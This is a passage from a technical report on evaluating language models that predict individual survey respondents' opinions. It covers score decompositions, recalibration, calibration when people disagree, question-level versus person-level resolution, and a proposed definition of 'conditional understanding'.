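A low resolution has two possible explanations. The description of each person may have contained little that bears on the question, or it may have contained plenty and the model failed to use it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate these cases with a version of the decomposition that works for any proper score. Let S be the forecast, C the actual rate of agreement among people who receive that forecast, and Q the actual rate among people with the same inputs, meaning everything the model was told about them. For the Brier score,

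Brier = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

where E stands for the average over people. The first term is the reliability term again. The second is the *grouping loss*, the cost of giving the same forecast to people whose inputs show that they differ. The third is what remains uncertain even to someone who makes perfect use of the inputs. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces a related version, with four terms, to Kull and Flach (2015).

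Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the formula with the same population of two equal groups at 90% and 10%. When the input is a person's group, the constant predictor's score of 0.25 consists of 0 for reliability, 0.16 for grouping loss and 0.09 for the remaining uncertainty. The correct predictor scores 0.09, all of it remaining uncertainty. The constant predictor's missing resolution counts as grouping loss because the model was given each person's group but made the same forecast for everyone. If it had not been given the group, its resolution would still be zero, but its grouping loss would be zero too.

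How much of the loss is irreducible depends on the model's inputs. Suppose, as before, that everyone in the older half of group A agrees and 80% of the younger half do. A model told only the group can do no better than 0.09. A model that also knew people's ages could get down to 0.08, because 0.01 of the loss comes from the difference between the two halves. If the prompt gives the age and the model ignores it, that 0.01 counts as grouping loss.

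For the log score, the grouping loss is I(Y; X | S), the mutual information between the answer and the inputs given the forecast. The remaining uncertainty is H(Y | X), the entropy of the answer given the inputs.

Nobody knows Q for real people. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating it with a strong reference model. For opinion surveys, that would be a predictor fitted on real respondents' answers, and its accuracy would limit the accuracy of the estimated grouping loss.

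### Four things "calibrated" can mean

Papers use terms such as "calibrated" and "matches the population" for conditions that differ greatly in strength. The table lists four of these conditions from weakest to strongest, each with a predictor that meets it but fails the next.

| Condition | Definition | Meets this but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the average | E[S] = E[Y] | Muted: the average forecast is 50%, but 90% of the people given 60% agree |
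| Calibrated given the forecast | P(Y = 1 \| S = s) = s | Constant: half of the people given 50% agree, but 90% of those in A do |
| Calibrated within groups | P(Y = 1 \| G = g, S = s) = s | Correct for A and B, but gives 90% to both halves of A, where the rates are 100% and 80% |
| Correct conditional probabilities | P(Y = 1 \| X = x) = s(x) | |

As long as a person's group is among the inputs, each condition implies all those above it. A forecast that is right for every combination of inputs stays right when averaged over the people in a group who share a forecast, then over groups, and then over forecasts. No condition implies those below it.

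Comparing a model's overall shares with a survey tests only the first condition. Comparing the shares within each group tests that condition once per group, which is still weaker than the third condition. For example, the predictor that swaps the shares of A's two halves gets the share for A as a whole right, but everyone in A to whom it gives an 80% chance of agreeing does agree.

A model gives the same forecast for any two people with identical descriptions, so even if it meets the strongest condition with age and group as inputs, it still can't identify which younger members of A disagree.

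### What recalibration can repair

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's forecasts after training. A researcher collects some real answers, works out how often people with each forecast actually agree, and uses the result to convert new forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the best possible conversion replaces each forecast with the actual rate among those who receive it. This removes the reliability term but can't reduce the grouping loss, because people who shared a forecast before the conversion still share one afterwards.

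With enough data, recalibration would bring the exaggerated, muted and reversed predictors to the correct predictor's Brier score of 0.09 and leave the constant predictor at 0.25. Recalibrating the reversed predictor may look like a trick, because it turns 10% into 90% and 90% into 10%, and the direction comes from the human answers rather than the model. Many recalibration methods don't allow the order of forecasts to be reversed. The best they can do for the reversed predictor is to give everyone 50%, which removes the miscalibration but also all of the resolution.

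The most common method, *temperature scaling*, is even more restricted. For a yes/no answer, it divides the log-odds of every forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same number. Dividing by about 0.18 turns the muted predictor's 60% and 40% into 90% and 10%. It doesn't change the constant predictor's forecasts, because their log-odds are zero.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado checked these results on simulated data with known true probabilities. Recalibration brought the reliability term close to zero for all three of their predictors and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the predictor a second relevant input reduced the grouping loss substantially, and rounding its forecasts to a few values increased it. On a real dataset of German credit records, recalibration improved a logistic regression's log score from 0.73 to 0.55 but worsened a random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63. The guarantee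 applies to recalibration based on the true rates, but recalibration estimated from limited data can worsen the score.

Combining models can also worsen calibration while improving resolution. In another of their examples, two models each forecast 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. Nobody agrees when both models forecast 25%, half of people agree when the models differ, and everyone agrees when both forecast 75%. Each model is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.1875. Their average is miscalibrated, since it forecasts 25% for a group in which nobody agrees. But it has twice the resolution and a better Brier score, about 0.156, so a researcher who selected on calibration alone would reject the more accurate forecast.

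### Estimating the terms

The actual rate for each forecast has to be estimated from the people who received it. If a model gives everyone a slightly different percentage, each observed rate comes from one person and is either 0% or 100%. Estimated resolution then reaches its maximum, even for random forecasts. Researchers therefore pool similar forecasts into bins, often ten, or fit a curve through them. Pohle uses kernel regression. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) develops methods for judging how uncertain the estimated terms are, and notes that isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, has been widely used recently.

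Small bins inflate both reliability and resolution. In a bin of 20 people drawn from an evenly split population, chance alone gives the observed rate a variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125, which adds about that much to each term. The two additions nearly cancel in the Brier score, but each is larger than the exaggerated predictor's entire reliability term.

Machine learning papers usually report *expected calibration error*, or ECE, in place of the reliability term. ECE uses the same bins but averages the absolute gap between forecast and rate. The muted predictor's ECE is 0.30, the exaggerated predictor's is 0.10 and the constant predictor's is 0.

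### Good ranking with poor calibration

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether language models can give sensible probabilities about people when the answer is uncertain. Using records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, they gave a model ten facts about each person, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts have different incomes, so a good model should often be unsure.

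To measure how well the 17 models told people apart, they used the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen low earner. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so miscalibration that keeps the order does not affect it. The table gives some of their results on 160,000 people. The constant forecast is not one of their results and was calculated for this report from the 37% of people in the test who earned more than $50,000.

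| Predictor | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini, option probabilities | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated probability | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Constant forecast of 37% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |

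The regression and the trees were trained on 1.5 million census records, and the language models were given none of them. Even so, most of the language models ranked people better than the regression did. But when Cruz and colleagues took the forecasts from the option probabilities, eight of the 17 language models had a worse Brier score than the constant forecast. These eight models had information about who earns more, but their miscalibration raised their Brier scores by more than that information lowered them.

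The two versions of Llama 3 70B resemble the muted and exaggerated predictors. They ranked people equally well, but the base model's forecasts stayed near 50% while the tuned model's were often close to 0% or 100%. Cruz and colleagues also varied the number of facts in the prompt for Mixtral 8x7B. The tuned version's forecasts were widely spread even when the prompt gave only place of birth and race, which predict income poorly. Asking tuned models to state a probability improved calibration for most of them, but usually lowered AUC slightly.

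They also checked calibration within groups. The tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people forecasts 17 percentage points lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The gap was 13 points for Yi 34B. Most other models had no gap that large, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

Later studies also found good ranking combined with poor calibration, though the form of the miscalibration varies. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covered a larger set of prediction tasks and often found forecasts that were consistently too high or consistently too low, whereas earlier work had reported overconfidence at both ends of the scale. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested eight models on 14 social science constructs. GPT-5-mini ranked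 cases best, with an alignment score of 0.605, but had a Brier score of 0.438. The much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B had a lower alignment score, 0.427, but its calibration error was less than half of GPT-5-mini's.

Ahnert and colleagues calculated Brier scores for individual respondents' survey answers and found that stated percentages did best, while token probabilities did poorly with most models. They present this as a result about calibration, but the Brier score also depends on resolution. Their comparison therefore can't show whether stated percentages were better calibrated, better at telling respondents apart, or both.

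### Calibration when people disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, object to a common way of measuring calibration. Researchers often have several people label each item and treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. They then compare a model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer matches the majority. Baan and colleagues consider an ideal model that reports exactly how people divide on every item. Its top answer always matches the majority, but its confidence is below 100% on items where people disagree, so by this measure it is underconfident.

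The objection also applies to the two groups. If the majority view in each group counts as the right answer, the correct predictor has 90% confidence and 100% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.10. The exaggerated predictor has an ECE of zero.

Baan and colleagues showed the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ideal model, built from the human votes, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier, had an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.03. But temperature scaling reduced the average total variation distance between RoBERTa's probabilities and the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues recommend measuring this distance for each item instead of ECE.

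Their argument against majority labels is convincing, but it doesn't apply to calibration as defined in this section, where the outcome is one person's actual answer. Their replacement also needs many votes per item. They describe it as a proper scoring rule, which is true when forecasts are compared with the true distribution of votes. With a single vote per item, it becomes the absolute error |p − y|, which rewards exaggeration. Five votes are still too few. If 90% of people would agree, a forecast of 100% misses the observed share of five votes by 0.10 on average, while the correct forecast of 90% misses it by 0.118.

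Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but replace the majority label with the label of one randomly drawn person. By this measure the ideal model is calibrated. They also show that recalibrating to majority labels can increase the error against individual labels. In a simulated example, temperature scaling lowered the error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. On ChaosNLI, the error against individual labels for a larger version of RoBERTa was 27.8%. Recalibrating to the majority reduced it to 10.6%, and recalibrating to one person's label per item reduced it to 2.8%, slightly lower than using all the votes. This is encouraging for work with surveys, which record one answer per person.

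*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) offers another reply, which is to compare the average forecast in each bin with the average of the human shares, without turning the shares into yes/no labels. This is a reasonable measure when shares are available, but part of the case for it is mistaken. ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the forecasts, so over many cases where the true rate is 51%, a 51% forecast has an error near zero and a 99% forecast has an error of 0.48. Leznik argues that ECE penalises the correct 51% forecast heavily, because each outcome is either 0 or 1, and so favours the 99% forecast, but concedes elsewhere in the paper that the error of a correct model tends to zero. That error stays above zero only when someone converts the probabilities into yes/no labels with a cutoff, which is the same problem that majority labels have.

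All of this assumes that the disagreement is genuine, as it is when people are asked for their own opinions and no underlying fact makes some answers wrong. When doctors label a scan, however, the patient either is or isn't ill, and some of the labels are wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases, recalibrating a model to match the annotators can make it less accurate about the truth.

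The measures that Baan and colleagues, Tao and colleagues and Leznik propose compare a model with how people divide on an item, regardless of who holds which view. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the improvement on such a comparison can come from fixing overconfidence. The researchers trained models to rate the severity of 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five people labelled each comment, and they were unanimous on only 4.1% of them. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the annotators' shares. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.182, and a 12-parameter conversion fitted to the shares lowered it to 0.144. Training a model on the shares and then recalibrating it achieved 0.137. Because five labels are a small sample, even a perfect model would have scored about 0.069. On two other datasets, the 12-parameter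 conversion added nothing to temperature scaling, but fixing overconfidence again accounted for much of the improvement.

One of those datasets, on irony, records the annotators' gender. A model that predicted the spread of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels, but the difference in fit between men and women didn't shrink. The model receives only the comment, so it predicts the same percentages for men and women. Recalibration can change those percentages, but they will still be the same for both groups.

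## Information about the question and information about the person

The decompositions so far cover answers to a single question. Surveys contain many questions, and evaluators often pool the forecasts and answers from all of them before computing a score. A model can then have positive resolution without using any information about the people answering.

Suppose 90% of people agree with one statement and 10% agree with another, and a model uses these overall shares as its forecasts for every person. Across both statements, half of all answers are "agree". Of the answers forecast at 90%, 90% are "agree", and of those forecast at 10%, 10% are. Resolution is therefore 0.4² = 0.16, the reliability term is zero and the Brier score is 0.09. The correct predictor for groups A and B had the same figures, even though this model treats all respondents alike. The AUC has the same problem, since it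 is 0.90 for the two statements together but 0.5, no better than chance, for either one alone.

### Scoring within each question

The remedy is to apply Murphy's formula to each question separately and then average. Let v_j be the fraction of all answers that belong to question j, and ȳ_j the overall rate of agreement on that question. Among the people who answer it, a fraction w_jk receive the forecast p_k, and a fraction q_jk of those agree. Then

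Brier = Σ v_j ȳ_j(1 − ȳ_j) − Σ v_j Σ w_jk(q_jk − ȳ_j)² + Σ v_j Σ w_jk(p_k − q_jk)²

The middle term, *person-level resolution*, compares each set of people only with others who answered the same question, so a model that gives everyone the same forecast scores zero on it.

| Predictor | Pooled uncertainty | Pooled resolution | Within-question uncertainty | Person-level resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
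| Repeats the shares of two questions (90% and 10%) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Correct for groups A and B on one question | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Pooling also affects calibration. Take all the answers that received the forecast p_k, and let q_k be their actual rate across all questions. The average of (p_k − q_jk)² over the questions equals (p_k − q_k)² plus the variance of the q_jk around q_k. If V is the average of this variance over all forecasts, then

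within-question reliability = pooled reliability + V

pooled resolution = person-level resolution + Σ v_j(ȳ_j − ȳ)² − V

V is never negative, so pooling can make a model look better calibrated than it is on individual questions, but never worse. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B agree with one statement, while 70% of A and 30% of B agree with a second. A model that forecasts 80% for A and 20% for B on both statements is perfectly calibrated when the answers are pooled. But it understates the difference between the groups on the first statement and exaggerates it on the second. Every forecast is off by 10 points, so the within-question reliability term is 0.01.

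### Earlier versions of the same problem

This problem is well known in meteorology. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best forecast for each is its usual range of temperatures. One island is warmer than the other, and the event to predict is a temperature above zero. The forecasts contain no information about any particular day, yet scores pooled across both islands show skill, and this apparent skill grows as the difference between the climates increases. If the event occurs on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, the pooled Brier score is 64% better than that of a constant 50% forecast.

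The effect is large in real forecasts too. When Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of heavy winter rain in the United States, one common skill score was about 0.415 with the whole country pooled, but about 0.28 when they scored six climate categories separately and averaged the results. They recommend checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero when run through the whole evaluation. For opinion surveys, the no-skill forecast is each question's overall share.

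Psychologists met the problem even earlier, in studies that asked people to guess how others would answer a questionnaire. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) split the error of such guesses into four components. Two concern the general level of the answers, one across everyone and one for each person. *Stereotype accuracy* is how well a judge knows the average answer to each item. *Differential accuracy* is how well the judge knows which people depart from that average, and in which direction. Cronbach warned that a judge could know the group's norms very well and still be unable to tell individuals apart. He also cited evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

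When resolution is estimated within each question, chance inflates it more, because each question has fewer answers than the whole survey. Another error can arise when an evaluator computes each person's no-skill forecast by averaging everyone else's answers. If 90 of 100 people agree, someone who agrees gets a forecast of 89/99, or 89.9%, and someone who disagrees gets 90/99, or 90.9%. These forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, in the wrong direction, although they contain no real information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.99 between a baseline of this kind and the true values. Computing the average from a separate set of respondents avoids this error.

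### Question averages in studies of simulated people

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show how much this matters for language models in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They examined four public datasets in which models had answered questions as particular people, and compared each model with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers to the same question. To isolate differences between people, they also subtracted each question's average human answer from both the human answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the remainders.

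| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the question average | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

On the same measure, the correct predictor for groups A and B would explain 0.16/0.25 = 64% of the variation. The muted, exaggerated and reversed predictors would also explain 64%, because a squared correlation, like resolution, does not depend on the size or direction of the predicted differences.

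The baseline had the advantage of using human answers to the same questions the models were predicting, so its higher accuracy does not prove that the models' predictions contained no information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to other participants in the same study, the 4.4% fell to at most 0.04%, which shows that the predictions did contain some. But accuracy figures around 75 barely measure this information, because a model can reach them without using anything about the person. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported the question average as a baseline.

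### A ladder of information

The question is one piece of information among several that a model might have. We can arrange these in a ladder, where each level includes everything below it: nothing, the question, the person's demographics, a description of the person's values, and the person's past answers. Let Q_0 be the overall rate of agreement across all answers, Q_1 the rate for the question, Q_2 the rate for that question among people with the same demographics, and so on up to Q_K. The best possible forecast at each level is the rate at that level. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that each step up improves the best possible score by the average divergence between the old rate and the new one. With the entropy e and divergence d from the general decomposition, the chain is

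e(Q_0) = E d(Q_0, Q_1) + E d(Q_1, Q_2) + … + E d(Q_{K−1}, Q_K) + E e(Q_K)

For the Brier score, each gain is E[(Q_k − Q_{k−1})²]. For the log score, it is the mutual information between the answer and the added facts, given everything already known.

Take the statement that 90% of group A and 10% of group B agree with, and add a second that 90% of each group agrees with. Suppose also that past answers show which fifth of each group is undecided on each statement. Half of the undecided people agree with the statement, and everyone else gives their group's usual answer.

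| What the predictor knows | Best possible Brier score | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | |
| The question | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| The question and the group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The question, the group and past answers | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Only the gains from information added after the question count towards person-level resolution, which reaches 0.12 here. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the information is added. If people's past answers also reveal their group, adding the group after the past answers gives no further gain.

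The chain describes perfect predictors. A real model's gain can be negative, because the model may use additional information badly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) makes the same distinction when it measures how much each additional annotator's rating helps to predict a panel's ratings. The gain equals a mutual information when it is computed from the true probabilities, but not necessarily when it is computed from a fitted model's predictions.

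### Measuring the steps with value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured most of this ladder on real data. A *value profile* is a short list of a person's likely values and beliefs, which a language model writes after reading some of that person's past ratings. A second model, the decoder, receives the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating. For comparison, the decoder instead receives the person's demographics, the past ratings themselves, or only the item.

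It used six datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one wave) | US opinion questions | 77 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 19,000 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of conversations | 990 | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 31,000 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion statements | 1,100 | 259 | 3,100 |
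| Prism | Preferred chatbot replies | 8,000 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, right or duty, such as individual liberty, rather than a person. Its ratings are judgments of what it implies for each action. The dataset therefore tests whether a decoder can apply a stated value, which is easier than working out a person's mixture of values.

Sorensen and colleagues divided the raters in half at random, trained on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this with five different splits. They also split each person's own ratings, so that the decoder never predicted a rating it had already seen. For the decoder, they fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 separately for each type of information. They did not train the model that wrote the profiles. The best profiles came from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

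Their measure is *usable information*, the drop in log loss when the decoder receives information about the person in addition to the item:

usable information = H(answer | item) − H(answer | item, person)

Each H is the average log score that a decoder trained with that input gets on the test raters. The baseline decoder already has the item, so knowledge of the questions alone does not increase usable information. If both decoders are perfectly calibrated, usable information equals person-level resolution under the log score. Miscalibration in the decoder that has the personal information reduces usable information.

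Usable information depends on the family of models used to extract it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives the example of encrypted text, which keeps all its information but is useless to a model that cannot decrypt it. If the family included every possible function, usable information would equal ordinary mutual information.

The table shows the results for the four large datasets in nats, the unit of the log score when it uses natural logarithms. The gain from the item is the entropy of all the ratings in the dataset minus the log loss of the decoder that received only the item.

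| Dataset | Gain from the item | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings | Loss remaining with past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.303 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.829 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.118 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.489 |
| DICES | 0.074 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.563 |
| ValuePrism | 0.152 | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.547 |

The three columns for information about the person are each measured relative to the item alone, so they can't be summed. Past ratings were the most useful on all four datasets, and profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the usable information in those ratings. On OpinionQA, a pooled evaluation would have given the decoder a score of 0.461 nats, but about two thirds of that came from information about the questions.

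Demographics helped substantially only on OpinionQA, where they included political ideology and party. Asking people whether they are conservative is already close to asking for their opinions. Ideology alone improved prediction by 0.091 nats and party by 0.069, whereas race improved it by 0.004 and sex, education and income by 0.002 each.

In the OpinionQA results, the gain from each kind of information also depends on the order in which it is added. Demographics and the profile together gave 0.158 nats, much less than the sum of their separate gains. The profile therefore added 0.030 nats for a decoder that already had the demographics, and the demographics added 0.041 for one that already had the profile. The gain from past answers grew gradually, from 0.023 nats with one answer to 0.117 with eight, the same as with the profile alone, and 0.158 with up to 32.

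Some measured gains were negative. On DICES, profiles written by a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, made predictions worse by 0.038 nats. The results for the two small datasets are too noisy to rank the types of information. On Prism, for example, profiles appeared to contain more than twice as much usable information as the ratings they summarised.

### Groups found from people's answers

The invented population has two groups that an evaluator can name in advance. Sorensen and colleagues also looked for groups in the ratings themselves. They computed the decoder's predictions under each of 100 candidate value profiles. An algorithm then chose the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each training rater was assigned to the best-fitting one. They used part of each new rater's ratings to assign that rater to a profile in the same way. Unlike many clustering methods,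 this doesn't require people to have rated the same items.

On DICES and OpinionQA, grouping people into two clusters kept more than half of the usable information in their past ratings, and eight clusters did at least as well as giving everyone an individual profile. On Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism, eight clusters kept only 46% and 23%. Disagreement about the toxicity of a conversation may therefore have a simple structure, with some people more tolerant than others, while disagreement about thousands of moral values is more complex.

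The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping. On OpinionQA, four clusters gave 0.109 nats, compared with 0.091 for political ideology. One cluster consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the algorithm had no access to demographics. On DICES, the clusters cut across every demographic characteristic in the data, so an evaluator who scored only demographic groups would have missed most of the predictable disagreement.

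### Calibration of the decoders

The trained decoders' probabilities closely matched the actual rates of each rating. Sorensen and colleagues trained them for only one pass through the data, partly to preserve this calibration. They show calibration in plots, but errors that cancel between items would not show up in a plot for a whole dataset.

Models were less well calibrated on datasets they had not been trained on. Instruction-tuned models were usually more accurate than base models, but base models had lower log loss on four of the six datasets because they were better calibrated.

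Calibrated probabilities allowed the researchers to simulate a panel of raters. They gave the decoder 100 profiles for each item and calculated how often two simulated raters would agree. These estimates correlated with the agreement of real raters on all three datasets where the researchers could test this, and the correlation was significant on two. The estimates explained less than 20% of the variation, but the observed agreement was very noisy because each item had only about five real raters.

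### Later studies of the ladder

Later work has mostly found that a person's past answers are more useful than their demographics for predicting their new answers. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the system that won a competition on predicting how individual annotators label texts. On the larger of two sarcasm and irony datasets, its error rate was 28.9% with the full prompt, 29.5% without demographics and 30.5% with one past example instead of about 16. On the other, removing demographics did not change the average error, but cutting the examples to one raised it from 0.156 to 0.185. The same annotators appeared in training and testing, so these results show that the system could predict known people's ratings of new texts, but not whether it could predict new people's ratings.

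In the Megastudy data, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation between people when given an empty description, 2.2% when given demographics and 4.4% when given the full record of earlier surveys. No other released model or prompt did better. The gains from adding information about each person can level off. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which built simulated respondents from socio-economic survey data, most of the improvement came as the share of each person's data rose from 25% to 75%. Adding the last quarter did not consistently improve the models' ranking of the answers.

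Richer information about a person may not help either. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison in which simulated people built from AI-led interviews were no more accurate than those built from fixed questionnaires. That comparison covered only marketing ratings and did not give the two methods equal amounts of information, so it is weak evidence about interviews on other subjects.

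### How much there is to know

Even a perfect model could not predict every answer. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate two reasons by imagining a predictor with access to everything relevant about a person's situation. Let Π be the probability of agreement given all of this, and Q the probability given only the model's inputs. For the Brier score,

E[Q(1 − Q)] = E(Q − Π)² + E[Π(1 − Π)]

The first term on the right is variation that the inputs don't contain. The second is noise, such as when a person chooses differently on another day for no lasting reason.

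Asking people the same questions twice lets us estimate the noise in their answers. In Twin-2K-500, about 2,000 people answered 49 questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612 between the two sets of answers. If an answer consists of a stable part plus independent noise, this correlation equals the stable part's share of the variance. No predictor could then explain more than 61.2% of the variance, and GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is about a twelfth of that. A person's own earlier answer also contains noise, so by itself it explains only 0.612², or 37%.

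Of the 61.2 points of stable variation, 54.8 came from how each person responded to particular questions, and 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, mostly on questions about support for policies. This fits the OpinionQA result that political labels were the most useful demographics.

Missing information explains only part of the shortfall. A simple regression on the same personal records explained 15.4% of the variation, almost three times as much as the model. The regression had learned from other participants' answers to each question, which the model had not seen, but its result still shows that the records contained information the model did not turn into correct predictions. These data don't show how much of the remaining gap to 61.2% a better method could close. The 61.2%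 ceiling also depends on the length of the interval, since a real change of mind within the four weeks counts as noise.

### A lookup table

High resolution doesn't show that a model understands people's views. A clerk could achieve it with a table that has one row for each demographic group and one column for each survey question. The clerk fills every cell with the actual share of the group that agrees, then predicts a person's answer by looking up the cell for that person's group and the question. For the invented population, this table is the correct predictor, which has perfect calibration and a resolution of 0.16.

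Researchers use such tables as baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) builds one from half of a survey's respondents and tests it on the other half. When a narrow group has no usable entry, the table uses a broader group, and then the overall answer shares for the question. It can therefore predict answers for people whose data weren't used to build it, so testing only on new people would not distinguish it from a model with deeper knowledge.

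A new question does distinguish them, because the table has no column for it. Someone who understood why group A agrees with a statement about taxes should be able to predict the group's reaction to a new proposal on public spending. Fine-tuned models sometimes behave more like the table. Ahn and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned by its developers on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 other experiments with different participants. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.5% and 1.8% respectively, so the training improved predictions for the experiments it covered and, if anything, made them worse for the others.

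Some training carries over to new questions, at least for groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a trained model on 278 new questions. The model's average total variation distance was 0.045, 12% lower than the 0.051 of a statistical model based on demographics. Nearly all the questions came from families of surveys that the model had seen in training, and the test compared shares of answers, not predictions for individuals.

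### A definition of conditional understanding

These results suggest a definition that a lookup table can't easily satisfy. A model has *conditional understanding* of a population's opinions to the extent that its person-level resolution exceeds a demographic baseline's on questions and people that were not in its training data.

The baseline is a table or regression fitted to other respondents' answers to the same questions. With enough respondents, a model can beat it only by telling apart people with the same demographics. In the invented population, the correct predictor scores 0.16, the same as the baseline. A model that could also use past answers to identify the undecided fifth of each group would reach 0.20 on that statement, and the extra 0.04 would count as conditional understanding if the statement and the people were new to the model.

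The definition applies to a model together with the information it receives. No model can beat an ideal demographic baseline if the prompt contains only demographics. Some questions leave little stable variation to predict, so evaluators should also report the best achievable score where they can estimate it.

#### Objections

The definition may be too strict. The baseline uses real answers to the new question, and anyone who has those answers has less need for a model. A model that could predict how groups differ on a question nobody had asked would be valuable, and many people would say it understood something, even if a later survey produced a better table. Comparing the model's resolution with zero as well as with the baseline would give credit for knowledge of group differences without confusing it with knowledge of individuals.

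Testing on new questions may also be too lenient, because a slightly better table could handle them by finding the most similar earlier question and repeating the person's answer to it. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested methods based on the similarity of questions' wording and found that recent language models did not always beat them. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) warns that withholding only the target question, while leaving closely related ones in the prompt, may raise scores. A question therefore needs to be new in substance as well as wording. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) comes closer to this. It describes people using their answers to a panel's regular surveys before 2023 and tests on later one-off surveys, often on topical subjects. How different a question must be is a matter of degree, and an evaluator could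 reasonably add a similarity method to the baselines.

The reversed predictor, which consistently mistakes who agrees for who disagrees, has as much resolution as the correct one, so it would satisfy the definition. The definition would exclude it if it required the improvement to appear in the within-question Brier score after recalibrating the forecasts on other questions only, without changing their order.

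A deeper objection is that predicting people's answers, even to new questions, isn't the same as understanding their views. People usually expect someone who understands a view to be able to explain the reasons for it, and the definition doesn't test this. Cronbach criticised psychologists for treating empathy as whatever empathy tests measure, and the same criticism could apply here. The definition is best read as a claim about what a model can predict. A model that understands individuals' opinions should meet the definition if it has enough information about those people, but meeting it doesn't prove that the model understands anyone's reasons.

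## Predicting one person's answer and matching a population

Predicting individuals and matching the overall shares don't conflict when a model gives each person's exact probability of agreeing, because the average of those probabilities is the overall share. But many studies of simulated respondents make the model give one definite answer for each person, and then more accurate individual predictions can make the match to the overall shares worse.

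### The majority-answer effect

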